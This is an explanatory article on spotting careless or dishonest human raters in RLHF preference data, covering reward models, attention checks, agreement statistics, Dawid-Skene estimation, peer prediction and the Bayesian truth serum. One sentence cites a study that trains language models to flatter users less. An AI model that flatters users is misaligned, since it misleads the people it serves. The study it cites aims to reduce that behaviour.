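# Detecting low-effort or dishonest raters in preference data without ground truth

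## Preference data and why its raters are hard to check

Preference data record which of two answers to the same prompt a person judged better. Companies use these data to train language models to give answers that people like. The people who compare the answers, called raters, annotators or labelers, usually work for pay through a data-labeling company. Many read carefully and report what they think, but some click at random to save time, and some report opinions they do not hold.

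Low-effort and dishonest raters are hard to tell apart from careful, honest ones because most preference judgments have no ground truth, meaning a correct label known independently of the raters. Since the mid-2000s, economists and computer scientists have designed scores that don't need ground truth and are based on the statistical relation between a rater's reports and other people's. In one of the earliest, the Bayesian truth serum, each person gives an answer and forecasts what others will answer, and answers that turn out to be more common than forecast score higher. Peer prediction is the general name for scores that use only the reports of other raters.

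### From a rater's choice to a trained model

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two answers, often both from the model being trained. The rater picks the better answer, sometimes on a graded scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Developers often reduce the grade to a plain choice before training. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, that it is appealing because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The choice is only relative, so the chosen answer may also be wrong, just less so than the other.

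A second model, the reward model, then learns from many such choices to give any answer a numerical score. The usual link between scores and choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, the probability that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂ is

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

The probability that an answer is chosen depends only on the gap between the two scores. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives the higher-scoring answer about 73%, and a lead of three points gives it about 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained eight reward models with this objective alone, on 26 million pairs labeled jointly by people and language models.

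In the last step, the developer trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization skips the reward model and trains the language model on the same pairs. In their standard form, both methods give a random click the same weight as a considered choice.

People still do some of the preference labeling for the newest models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 mentions "preference selection" among the tasks of the company's crowd workers, and OpenAI includes information from human trainers in GPT-5.6's training data. According to Lambert, nobody outside the companies knows how they divide preference labeling between people and AI models. Human labeling is expensive, and Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 as small. In his description, the data arrives weekly over about six weeks and a good deal of the first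 batches is wasted, so a buyer has to catch bad raters quickly.

### Why nobody can mark a single label wrong

Careful raters can disagree about which of two answers is better. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual labels in two datasets where several raters had judged each pair. Raters disagreed about which answer was better on about 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other, even after the researchers set aside cases where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. In one pair, the prompt was whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer was 356 words on factors to consider, and the other was 53 words saying that it depends on the person. A rater could choose either without making a mistake. When the researchers sorted a sample of the disputed pairs by cause, differences over length appeared in 38% and 44% of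 cases, and errors in the answers in only 14% and 24%. However, the researchers judged these causes themselves, and a careless click on two answers of unequal length would look much like a difference of taste.

Data collectors face the same ambiguity. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open dataset from NVIDIA, collected three to five labels per pair and excluded pairs with large disagreement from reward-model training. The paper suggests that the task may have been too subjective or the raters may have missed something important, but the labels alone could not show which.

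Close calls make matters worse. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, use a simple model of a rater who treats a fraction η of the items carefully and flips a coin on the rest. If a share p of the population prefers the first answer, this rater picks it with probability

ηp + (1 − η)/2

If 90% of people prefer the first answer in a pair, a fully careful rater picks it 90% of the time, and one who is careful on half the items and guesses on the rest picks it 70% of the time. This difference can be detected with enough such pairs. When a pair splits the population evenly, the formula gives 50% for any value of η, so the label carries no information about care. Liu, Wang and colleagues found that the preference was vague for most pairs in three of the four preference datasets they examined.

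No practical test of the finished model could isolate a typical rater's contribution. The same researchers cite experiments in which models got worse as the share of noisy labels rose, but one rater can add only a little to that share. In Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons, the median rater supplied 67, or about 0.03% of the total. Developers also pool each rater's labels with everyone else's, and often with labels from AI models, then judge the resulting model on dozens of measures.

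### The kinds of rater and the three questions about them

The necklace pair shows the kinds of rater a check would have to distinguish. Suppose most people prefer the long answer.

| Kind of rater | What this rater does with the necklace pair | Made an effort? | Reported their own view? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Reads both answers, finds the long one more useful, picks it | Yes | Yes |
| Random | Clicks without reading | No | Has none to report |
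| Always the same side | Picks the answer on the left, as on every other pair | No | Has none to report |
| Copying a language model | Pastes the pair into a chatbot and enters its choice | Very little | No |
| Deliberately misreporting | Likes the short answer, picks the long one because reviewers seem to reward detail | Yes | No |
| Honest but in a minority | Reads both answers, likes the short one, picks it | Yes | Yes |

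The careful rater and the honest rater in a minority have the same entries in both columns. They differ only in how much they agree with other people, which is not evidence of how either one behaved. Yet a rater can lose the job for low agreement. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), an earlier NVIDIA dataset, the vendor discarded the work of raters who consistently disagreed with others.

Some of these raters are easier to spot than others. When the two answers appear in random order, a rater who always picks the left one agrees with other raters no more often than someone who flips a coin, but is easier to detect because the chosen position never changes. Copying is partly a matter of degree. The rules for Skywork-Reward-V2 allowed raters to consult language models and search engines but prohibited them from leaving the whole judgment to a model, and a label doesn't show which the rater did. Raters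 may also misreport for reasons other than pay. Liu, Wang and colleagues cite earlier work on raters who distort their reports to pull the combined result toward their own interests. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some people answer without any settled preference.

*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) places all raters on one scale of quality. It multiplies the score gap in the Bradley-Terry formula by a number for each rater, which is 1 for an ideal rater, 0 for a random one and −1 for an adversary who systematically inverts the ranking. The algorithm estimates these numbers together with the scores of the answers and needs no known labels. However, the model assumes that one ranking of the answers holds for everybody, so an honest rater whose tastes run against that ranking gets a low or negative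 number, just as an adversary does.

A single scale merges three questions about a rater: whether they made an effort, whether they reported what they think, and whether what they think is right.

How much of the text a rater reads has no simple link to the quality of the label. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text of 1,000 preference pairs so that raters had to uncover the words with a mouse. Three people judged each pair. Raters often skipped the ends of answers, especially of the answer they went on to reject. But raters who agreed with each other had uncovered about the same share of words as raters who disagreed (58% against 57%), so skimming alone did not seem to reduce agreement. Agreement with the original dataset was also weak, as the new choices matched its labels 59% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips.

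The second question, honesty, is whether raters report the opinion they actually hold. The third is whether that opinion is right, and what counts as right depends on what the company asked for. If the task is to prefer factually correct answers, a diligent and sincere rater can still be wrong, for example by choosing a fluent explanation of an algorithm that contains an error they lack the training to notice. If the task is to state a personal taste, being right requires little more than knowing one's own taste. The instructions for Community Alignment asked for personal taste, telling raters to rely solely on their own opinion and ignore what the company or other people might value. A rater who guessed the popular answer would have broken these instructions, even though their ratings would have agreed with more people's.

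### How data collectors check raters now

Community Alignment is among the best-documented recent preference datasets. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta collected it in two waves in 2025 from 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who were paid $28 to $90 an hour. Each rater had to complete ten practice tasks before the main work, which involved choosing among four answers instead of the usual two.

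During practice, 9.4% of tasks were attention tests, in which only one answer was related to the prompt. For example, a request for a high-school science essay came with one essay, a text about booking a Mediterranean cruise, a recipe and a joke. The organizers removed anyone who failed two or more of these tests. Raters did ten practice tasks each, which works out to about one test per rater, so this rule could have caught few people unless they did extra practice. The organizers also held back each group of about 500 raters until the group had passed at least 85% of its tests.

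As a second check, raters explained their choices in writing, and auditors graded a random sample of more than 1,000 conversations as low, medium or high quality. In the main phase, the organizers asked for a reason for 28% of the labels. They removed raters who repeatedly gave poor reasons or pasted the same text, or who seemed to have used an AI tool to write their reasons. Over the whole project, they removed more than 350 raters for failing several checks.

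Attention tests screen out people who do not read at all. A rater who clicks at random passes a four-option test a quarter of the time and a two-option test half the time, so a handful of tests exposes most of them. But a rater who glances at the first line of each answer will pass, as will one who copies a chatbot or lies about their taste. The design of the test can also favor a particular shortcut. In a study of harmful images, *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), the correct response on all five attention checks was "Not at all harmful". Anyone who gave that response to every image would have passed them all, so the researchers separately flagged raters who gave it more than 35 times and reviewed their work by hand. An honest rater who saw little harm in the images could also have been flagged.

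Gold questions are items with a known answer that the organizers mix into the ordinary work to test whether a rater applies the instructions as intended. *DARC* (2026), a paper on disagreement among raters, uses a protocol in which attention checks and gold questions together make up about 10% of items. The protocol excludes anyone who fails more than two attention checks or strays too far from the known answer on more than 20% of the gold questions. Shejole and colleagues say that gold sets are the default on many platforms but are often unavailable, and that rater time spent on them is costly.

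Preference raters are hard to check against known answers because experts can disagree about which answer is right. *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of AI models as judges, used three expert passes over each gold item and accepted any rating between the lowest and highest expert ratings. This is fair to raters, but the wider the range, the less the item tests. Keeping only the items on which experts agree gives a stricter test on easy cases, but shows little about how a rater behaves on close ones, where a guess is hardest to notice.

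The remaining option is to have an expert relabel some of a rater's work. This can catch plain violations, such as a preference for an answer with an obvious error. On matters of taste, a mismatch shows only that the expert and the rater disagree, and when the answers in most pairs are close in quality, the expert must check hundreds of labels per rater to judge that rater reliably. Liu, Wang and colleagues observe that a company with the budget for this could hire the experts to do the labeling, but would then need a way to assess the experts. They propose showing raters some items twice and checking whether the two choices match.

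### Scoring rules, common priors and equilibria

Peer prediction builds on an idea from economics called a scoring rule, a formula announced in advance that turns a report into a number, and often the number into pay. In the classic use, weather forecasting, a forecaster might give a 70% chance of rain, and the formula compares that forecast with whether it rained. Under a well-designed rule, forecasters who want the highest average score can do no better than state the chance they believe. Preference data have no observed outcome to compare with a rater's report, so peer prediction uses the reports of other raters, who may themselves be careless or dishonest.

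Other raters' reports are useful because a rater's own opinion is evidence about what the others will report. Economists use the word signal for what a rater privately concludes from an item before deciding what to report. A common prior is the assumption that, before seeing the item, all raters hold the same beliefs about how often each signal occurs and how one person's signal relates to another's. Suppose everyone believes that a randomly chosen rater will prefer the longer of two answers 60% of the time. Someone who reads the pair and prefers the long answer has reason to raise that figure, say to 70%, while someone who prefers the short answer has reason to lower it, say to 45%. Assuming a common prior makes the mathematics manageable, but it is a strong assumption for raters who come from different countries and have never met.

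An equilibrium is a pattern of behavior in which nobody can raise their own expected score by changing course alone. Suppose a company pays a rater each time their choice matches that of one other rater, and raters hold the beliefs just given. If everyone else is honest, a rater who likes the long answer expects to match 70% of the time by reporting it and 30% by reporting the short one. A rater who likes the short answer expects to match 55% of the time by reporting it and 45% by reporting the long one. Both do best by telling the truth, so honesty is called a truthful equilibrium. The same payment rule also has an uninformative equilibrium, in which all the raters pick the longer answer without reading either. They match every time and save themselves the work, while a lone honest reader among them would go unpaid for every pair where they liked the short answer.

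## Agreement with other raters as a measure of quality

The simplest way to judge raters without ground truth is output agreement, the share of items on which a rater and a peer gave the same label, usually averaged over several peers. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) traces the idea to a computer game that von Ahn and Dabbish built in 2004. The game showed two players the same image and rewarded them if they described it with the same word. It paired players at random for each image and banned certain words, which made collusion difficult.

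AI companies have differed over whether to select raters by agreement. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) contrasts two projects from 2022. OpenAI did so, while Anthropic let its raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and banned only the few whose work was very poor.

Agreement is informative because careful raters read the same text and tend to notice the same things, while random clicks match other ratings only by chance. But raters who make the same mistake also agree, as Passonneau and Carpenter (2014) point out in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*. With only two possible labels, any two raters who are both wrong about an item agree on it.

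### A rater who always gives the common answer

Suppose raters mark model answers as harmful or not harmful, and 10% of the answers are harmful. Careful raters are right 80% of the time on both kinds of answer and make mistakes independently. Two of them agree when both are right (0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of items) or both are wrong (0.2 × 0.2 = 4%), so their output agreement is 68%.

Another rater marks everything "not harmful" without reading. This rater agrees with a careful one whenever the careful one says "not harmful", which happens on 80% of the harmless answers and 20% of the harmful ones:

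0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%

The rater who reads nothing scores six points higher than the careful raters. More data would only make this ranking more certain, because the scores approach these averages as the number of items grows.

Even if the company had a full set of correct labels, counting right answers would rank the rater who reads nothing, who is right on 90% of items, above the careful raters, who are right on 80%. *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Raykar and Yu, 2012) uses a measure that does not depend on how common each label is. The measure is the share of harmful items that a rater marks correctly (the sensitivity) plus the share of harmless items that the rater marks correctly (the specificity), minus 1. Careful raters get 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. Someone who always says "not harmful" gets 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, as does someone who flips a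 coin. The two shares are difficult to estimate when nobody knows which items are harmful.

### Subtracting the agreement expected by chance

The usual repair for output agreement leaves the correct labels unknown and adjusts for luck. If A is the observed agreement and C is the agreement expected by chance, the corrected score is

(A − C) / (1 − C)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than luck would produce.

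Cohen's kappa calculates C, the agreement expected by chance, from how often each rater uses each label. A careful rater in the example says "harmful" on 26% of items, and most of these are false alarms because harmless answers far outnumber harmful ones. Two such raters would agree on 0.26² + 0.74² = 61.5% of items if they assigned their labels at random. They actually agree on 68%, so their kappa is (0.68 − 0.615) / (1 − 0.615) = 0.17. A rater who always says "not harmful" agrees with a careful rater on 74% of items, which is exactly the agreement expected by chance, so kappa for that pair is 0. Kappa therefore ranks the careful raters above the one who always says "not harmful", even though their raw agreement is lower.

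Krippendorff's alpha uses the same formula but calculates C from all the raters' labels pooled together. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) explains that alpha also works with missing labels, more than two raters and ordered scales such as one to five stars. Values below 0 indicate systematic disagreement, and *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) notes that they can occur for rare categories. In the harm example, the rater who always says "not harmful" has an alpha of −0.15 with a careful peer, because alpha also falls when two raters use a label at different rates. An honest rater with an unusually strict idea of harm would have a lower alpha for the same reason.

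Chance correction makes scores hard to compare across tasks. People who are right 80% of the time can have a kappa of only 0.17, but the same people would reach 0.36 if half the answers were harmful. Real judgments show a similar effect. For *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues asked people to judge search results. When choosing between two rankings, raters agreed 72.1% of the time, for a kappa of 0.42. For a label that raters applied in only 11.8% of cases, they agreed about 88% of the time, but kappa was almost the same, at 0.41. A company that dismissed everyone below a fixed kappa would therefore treat equally careful people differently depending on the task.

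Gwet's AC1 is an alternative that assumes less chance agreement when one label dominates. In that study, it raised the score for the rare label from 0.41 to 0.85. In the harm example, however, AC1 again gives the higher score to the rater who reads nothing.

| Score, with a careful rater as the peer | Careful | Always "not harmful" | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output agreement | 68% | 74% | 50% |
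| Cohen's kappa | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.17 | −0.15 | −0.06 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.05 |

### Shuffling the two answers

With preference pairs, a simpler protection against raters who always give the same response is to shuffle the two answers separately for each rater. Someone who always picks the left side then agrees with other raters on about 50% of pairs, while careful raters who choose the better answer 80% of the time agree with each other on 68%. Chance agreement is 50% for everyone, so kappa equals 2A − 1, where A is the observed agreement rate, and ranks raters exactly as output agreement does. The shuffle has to be separate for each rater because two people who always picked the left side would agree on every pair if they saw the same order.

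Shuffling the answers works because left and right have no meaning in themselves. A tie means the same thing in either order, so someone who marks every pair "about equally good" can outscore careful raters on a task with many ties. Ratings such as four stars or "not harmful" do not depend on position either. On a graded scale, shuffling protects the direction of a preference but not its strength, so a rater can still choose "slightly better" every time. It also does not stop raters from following a rule about the text, such as always picking the longer answer.

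### Estimating the labels and the error rates together

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a way to estimate each rater's error rates in patient records when the true responses were unknown. Their model assumes that every item has a hidden correct label and that every rater has a fixed probability of reporting each label given the correct one. For harm labels, this means each rater has one sensitivity and one specificity.

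Both the correct labels and the raters' error rates are unknown, so the method starts with a guess at the labels. It then alternates between estimating the error rates from the current labels and re-estimating the labels, using the error rates to weight each rater's answer. In the two-label version that Raykar and Yu describe, the first guess comes from the raters' votes, so an item that three of four raters marked harmful starts with a 75% probability of being harmful.

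1. Estimate the error rates from the current probabilities. A rater's sensitivity is the share of harmful items that they marked harmful, where an item with a 75% probability counts as three quarters of a harmful item and one quarter of a harmless one. The calculation for specificity is the same with the harmless portions. The average probability over all items gives p, the estimated share of harmful items.

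2. Recalculate each item's probability from the error rates, using Bayes' rule:

   probability of harm = p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b)

Here a is the probability of the observed labels if the item is harmful, and b is their probability if it is harmless. Each is a product of one factor per rater, because the model assumes that raters err independently.

The two steps repeat until the numbers stop changing.

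Suppose three careful raters from the example and one who always says "not harmful" label a very large set of items. The first pass through step 1 gives each careful rater a sensitivity of 59% and a specificity of 82%, and the fourth rater 0% and 100%. On Raykar and Yu's measure, the careful raters already score 0.41 and the fourth scores 0. Further passes slowly bring the careful raters' sensitivity and specificity to the true 80%. The fourth rater's labels don't affect step 2, because they multiply both a and b by 1.

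The method can also overrule a majority. When two of the three careful raters mark an item harmful and the third does not, the final probability of harm is only 31%. Harmless items are nine times as common as harmful ones, so most of these two-to-one votes are on harmless items.

These estimates still depend on most raters being better than chance. The model would fit the data equally well if every hidden label were flipped and every rater's errors were reversed to match, and only the starting vote favors one version over the other. Passonneau and Carpenter warn that with too many adversarial raters, the model cannot tell true labels from false ones. The estimates also depend on raters making errors independently, so raters who copy from the same language model can look the most reliable. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*,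 note that copied answers are sometimes more closely correlated than careful ones.

The assumption of a hidden correct label is natural for a diagnosis but doubtful for a preference. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) applies the same kind of estimation to preference pairs and assumes that each pair has a true preference, which reflects the difference in quality between the two responses. Ghafouri and colleagues question whether combining conflicting labels recovers such a preference. Assuming a true preference means that honest minority tastes count as errors, as they do on the single scale of quality that Shejole and colleagues use.

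### The incentive to conform

When pay or future work depends on agreement, raters also have a reason to change what they report. Suppose a careful rater in the harm example concludes that an answer is harmful. Careful raters each say "harmful" on 26% of all items, and two of them both say it on 10%, so the chance that a careful peer will agree is 10/26, or 38%. Reporting "not harmful" gives a 62% chance of a match. The rater therefore earns more by hiding their view, and harmful answers, which the company most wants to find, go unmarked.

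Output agreement rewards honesty only if each rater thinks a peer is more likely to give the same answer as they would than any other answer. *Peer Truth Serum* (2017) calls this the self-dominating condition. It doesn't hold for raters who expect to be in the minority. Lehmann gives the example of a player who recognizes an Iberian lynx in a picture but types "lynx" because few partners would know the species. Chance correction removes the reward for always giving the common label, but it doesn't protect raters with unusual tastes. A rater who usually likes the answers that others reject would have a negative kappa if they were honest and a positive one if they imitated the majority.

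When raters are rewarded for agreeing with each other, the incentive to misreport can spread from a few borderline cases. Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, consider raters who form an impression of quality on a continuous scale, where 0 is average, and are told to report "high" if it exceeds 0.1. On average, raters with impressions above 0.1 can expect 64% of peers to agree with them. But a rater whose impression is 0.11 can expect only 48% of peers to report "high", and so does better to report "low". Once borderline raters switch, the effective threshold rises and the next group has the same reason to switch. In this model, everyone eventually reports "low".

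Choices between two answers can avoid this problem. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proves that rewarding agreement on pairwise comparisons makes honesty an equilibrium if neither answer is the favorite in advance and every rater sees a noisy version of the same underlying order. A rater who prefers one answer then always has reason to think a peer will probably prefer it too. The main results exclude ties. The assumptions also exclude a rater who likes short answers and knows that most people like long ones, since that rater can tell which answer is the favorite.

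### The original peer prediction method

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) proposed the first peer prediction method, designed for online reviews. A buyer who has a bad experience with a highly rated eBay seller still expects the next buyer to be satisfied, so a reward for agreement would encourage a false good review. The method instead rewards a report for how well it helps predict a peer's report, even if the two do not match.

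The rater gives only a label, and the system converts it into a forecast of the peer's label. In the harm example, the system knows that 10% of answers are harmful and that careful raters are right 80% of the time. If the rater reports "harmful", the system forecasts a 38% chance that the peer will say "harmful". If the rater reports "not harmful", the forecast is 22%. The system then compares the forecast with the peer's actual label using a proper scoring rule, which rewards honest forecasts. One such rule is the natural logarithm of the forecast probability of the peer's actual label. These scores are negative, and those closer to zero are better.

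A rater who concludes that an answer is harmful believes there is a 38% chance that the peer will agree. Using unrounded probabilities, the expected scores are

reporting "harmful": 0.385 × ln 0.385 + 0.615 × ln 0.615 = −0.67

reporting "not harmful": 0.385 × ln 0.216 + 0.615 × ln 0.784 = −0.74

Honest reporting now has the higher expected score, although "not harmful" is still more likely to match the peer. A rater who concludes that the answer is harmless has an expected score of −0.52 for reporting honestly and −0.59 for reporting "harmful".

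The same argument covers any number of labels. If a rater believes that a peer will give label k with probability pₖ, and a false report leads to a forecast of qₖ, the expected loss from the false report is the sum over all labels of pₖ ln(pₖ/qₖ). This sum is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and positive otherwise. An honest report leads the system to forecast what the rater believes, so no other report can do better. The argument assumes an honest peer, so truth-telling is an equilibrium rather than the best choice whatever others do. Different conclusions must also lead to different forecasts, or the rater would earn the same for any report.

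The method also rewards reading, but only slightly. A careful rater averages −0.560 per item, while someone who always says "not harmful" averages −0.578. Miller and colleagues show that multiplying all the scores by a large enough number will compensate raters for their effort. If a rater values the effort of reading an answer at ten cents, the multiplier in this example must be at least $5.30 per point, and pay for a single item could then vary by almost $7 depending on the labels. Averaging the score over several peers makes pay depend less on luck.

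Like paying raters for matching, this method has an uninformative equilibrium. If every rater says "not harmful" without reading, each scores −0.24 per item, far better than honest raters do. Miller and colleagues suggest choosing each rater's peer at random after the reports are in, and having raters fund one another's payments so that they cannot all gain by colluding.

The greatest practical limit is that the system needs the raters' common prior. Suppose a rater recognizes a prompt as a type for which half the answers are harmful, while the system still uses a prior of 10%. After reading this answer and judging it harmless, the rater believes there is a 32% chance that a peer will say "harmful". If the rater honestly reports "not harmful", the system's forecast of that chance is only 22%. Reporting "harmful" has the better expected score, −0.64 against −0.66, so the rule rewards a careful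 rater for lying.

Preference pairs make the prior especially hard to supply. If the system treats the two shuffled answers as equally likely to be preferred and allows no ties, both possible reports have the same probability of a match, and the method rewards exactly what output agreement does. Protecting a rater who prefers the less popular answer requires knowing in advance, for every new pair, which answer is more popular and by how much. Miller and colleagues propose estimating such figures from past ratings, but those ratings could come from careless or conforming raters. According to Zhang, Pang and colleagues, later work removed the need for this knowledge by using raters' answers to many similar questions, so that a score can subtract the agreement between raters' answers to unrelated items.

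Miller and colleagues also suggest asking raters how common they believe each kind of item is, preferably before they see the item. The system could then calculate forecasts that the rater would accept, but each rater would have to supply probabilities as well as a label.

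## The Bayesian truth serum: rewarding answers more common than predicted

The Bayesian truth serum doesn't require the company to know the raters' prior. Drazen Prelec, a behavioral economist at MIT, introduced it in *Science*, in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (2004). For a preference pair, the truth serum would ask each rater two questions:

1. Which answer do you prefer, A or B?
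2. What percentage of the other raters will prefer each answer?

The forecasts replace the prior the company would otherwise have to supply. Lehmann explains that a person's opinion and forecast together imply what they believed before forming the opinion. Lehmann adds that one person's forecast would be enough if everyone really shared the same prior. The truth serum instead averages everyone's forecasts. It works only for questions with a fixed list of answers, such as A or B, or the steps of a graded scale.

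### The information score and the prediction score

Each rater receives two scores. The information score depends on the answer they chose. For answer k, it is

ln(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ)

Here x̄ₖ is the share of raters who chose answer k, and ȳₖ is the geometric mean of the shares that raters forecast for it. The score is positive if the answer was more common than forecast and negative if it was less common. Everyone who chose the same answer gets the same information score.

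The geometric mean of n forecasts is the nth root of their product. Low forecasts lower it more than they lower an ordinary average. If four raters forecast 30% for B and a fifth forecasts 1%, the ordinary average is 24% but the geometric mean is 15%.

A high forecast for an answer lowers its score, although the truth serum is commonly misread as rewarding answers people expect to be common. Prelec (2019), in *“Truth serum” mechanisms for survey research*, describes the winning answer as the one most popular relative to predictions. If everyone forecasts 90% for A and 90% choose it, A scores 0. If only 85% choose it, A scores −0.06, while B, with 15% against a forecast of 10%, scores +0.41. Being rare doesn't by itself raise an answer's score, since an answer that 5% of raters choose against a forecast of 10% scores −0.69.

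The prediction score depends on the rater's own forecast. If yₖ is the share the rater forecast for answer k, the score is the sum over all answers of

x̄ₖ ln(yₖ / x̄ₖ)

A perfect forecast scores 0 and any other forecast scores less. If 40% of raters choose B, a forecast of 30% costs 0.02 points and a forecast of 10% costs 0.31. The total is

information score + α × prediction score

where α is a positive weight that the organizer chooses.

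### Why the honest answer is the best bet

Because raters treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's, those who prefer an answer predict a higher share for it than those who don't. The average prediction includes both groups, so each rater should expect the crowd to underestimate how many people share that rater's opinion.

The 2004 article uses the example of a coin of unknown bias. Suppose each person privately sees one toss of the same coin, and every possible bias is equally likely beforehand. Someone who sees heads raises their estimate of the share of heads from 50% to 67%, and someone who sees tails lowers it to 33%. A person who saw heads therefore expects about two thirds of the others to have seen heads and forecast 67%, and one third to have seen tails and forecast 33%, which gives an average forecast of 56%. Because this person's own estimate is 67%, they expect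 heads to be more common than forecast and tails to be less common, at 33% against an average forecast of 44%.

In a very large group of honest people, someone who saw heads has an expected information score of +0.14 for reporting heads and −0.63 for reporting tails. The scores are swapped for someone who saw tails.

The argument also applies to raters who know they are in the minority, whom output agreement would reward for lying. Suppose everyone initially expects 90% of raters to prefer the long answer in a pair. Someone who prefers the long answer raises their estimate to 91%, and someone who prefers the short answer lowers theirs to 81%. A rater who prefers the short answer therefore expects only 19% of the others to agree. But most of the others will forecast 9% for the short answer, so this rater expects an average forecast of about 11%. Because the rater expects the short answer to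 be more common than predicted, reporting it honestly has the higher expected score.

### What the theorem guarantees

Prelec proved that the rule works for a very large group whose members share a prior. The theorem has three parts:

1. Honesty is an equilibrium, for forecasts as well as answers.
2. The average information score is higher when everyone is honest than in any other equilibrium.
3. If α = 1, the total scores of the group always sum to zero. When everyone is honest, each person's total is the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual split of opinion, plus a constant that is the same for everyone.

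The second part has an exception when every rater reports the opposite of what they prefer and forecasts accordingly, because each then gets the same score as under honesty. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) uses the truth serum to train language models to flatter users less. It shows that with two possible answers, this reversal is the only exception. A group that agrees to give one answer and forecasts 100% for it gets an information score of 0.

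The advantage of honesty in the second part also applies only to the information score. With α = 1, the average total is zero whether the raters read carefully or all click A and forecast that 100% will choose it. Careful reading takes effort, so raters who could coordinate would be better off clicking A. Setting α below 1 gives an honest group a positive average total, but it also weakens the incentive to forecast honestly in small groups.

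The third part implies that honest people can get very different totals. Suppose 80% of the tosses in the coin example are heads and everyone reports truthfully. With α = 1, those who saw heads get +0.28 each and those who saw tails get −1.11, because seeing tails led them to a worse estimate of the coin.

### Why one pair cannot show who was honest

Now suppose 40% of raters choose B in a preference pair and everyone had forecast 30%. B scores ln(0.40/0.30) = +0.29 and A scores ln(0.60/0.70) = −0.15, even though most raters chose A. The crowd as a whole averages

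0.6 × (−0.15) + 0.4 × 0.29 = +0.02

A rater who clicks at random chooses each answer half the time and has an expected score of +0.07. This is higher than the honest raters' average because random clicking picks B more often than honest raters do. The score on a single pair can show which answer was more common than predicted, but not which raters were honest.

A second pair can reverse the result. Suppose only 20% choose B this time, against a forecast of 35%.

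| Information score | First pair | Second pair | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | −0.15 | +0.21 | |
| Answer B | +0.29 | −0.56 | |
| Honest crowd, average | +0.02 | +0.05 | +0.08 |
| Random clicker, expected | +0.07 | −0.18 | −0.11 |

A company therefore has to add up a rater's scores over many pairs. *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* similarly sums each survey respondent's scores over all questions. Under the beliefs in the coin example, honest people average +0.14 per question and random clickers −0.25, so the average gap between their totals grows with every question.

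The scores are useful for comparing raters within a group, but not for judging a whole group. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that a group's average information score is never negative, whatever its members do, and is zero only when all the forecasts are identical and exactly right. A group of only random clickers would therefore get a positive average if its forecasts were poor.

Adding up scores also helps only if the forecasts aren't always wrong in the same direction. In an example from Mytsyk and colleagues, forecasts for both answers are close to 50%, but 90% of the group actually favors one of them. A rater who always gives that answer scores +0.59, while honest raters average +0.37. On an item where only 10% favor that answer, the same rater scores −1.61, so honest raters score higher overall if the two kinds of item are equally common. Preference pairs may not balance out this way. If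 most people prefer longer answers and raters keep forecasting an even split, someone who picks the longer answer without reading could outscore honest raters indefinitely.

### Too few raters per pair

Honesty is also the best strategy in a large enough finite group, but the size required depends on the raters' prior, which the company doesn't know. In most preference datasets, the group rating each comparison is far too small. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) reports that the MultiPref dataset has 10,461 comparisons, each rated by two crowd workers and two experts. In the PRISM dataset, only one person judges each conversation. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses a dataset in which most comparisons have a single labeler. None of these datasets includes raters' forecasts of each other's choices, so a company could not apply the truth serum to them afterwards.

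The rule cannot work with one rater per pair. The rater's own answer always has a 100% share, so with α = 1 the information and prediction scores cancel, and the total is 0 whatever the rater answers or predicts.

With five raters, chance often decides which answer is surprisingly common. In the earlier example, 40% of people prefer B and everyone forecasts 30%. About a third of randomly drawn groups of five include at most one rater who prefers B. B's share in those groups is 20% or less, so A becomes the surprisingly common answer.

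The formula can also favor one answer when the forecasts are perfect. Suppose 30% of people prefer B and everyone forecasts exactly 30%, so neither answer should have an advantage. The formula counts a rater's own choice in the actual share. In a group of five, that choice adds 20 percentage points to the share of whichever answer the rater picks, which is a proportionally larger increase for the rarer answer. If the other four raters are honest, picking B has an expected information score of +0.29 and picking A only +0.05. A rater who picked the less popular answer regardless of preference would outscore the honest raters on average.

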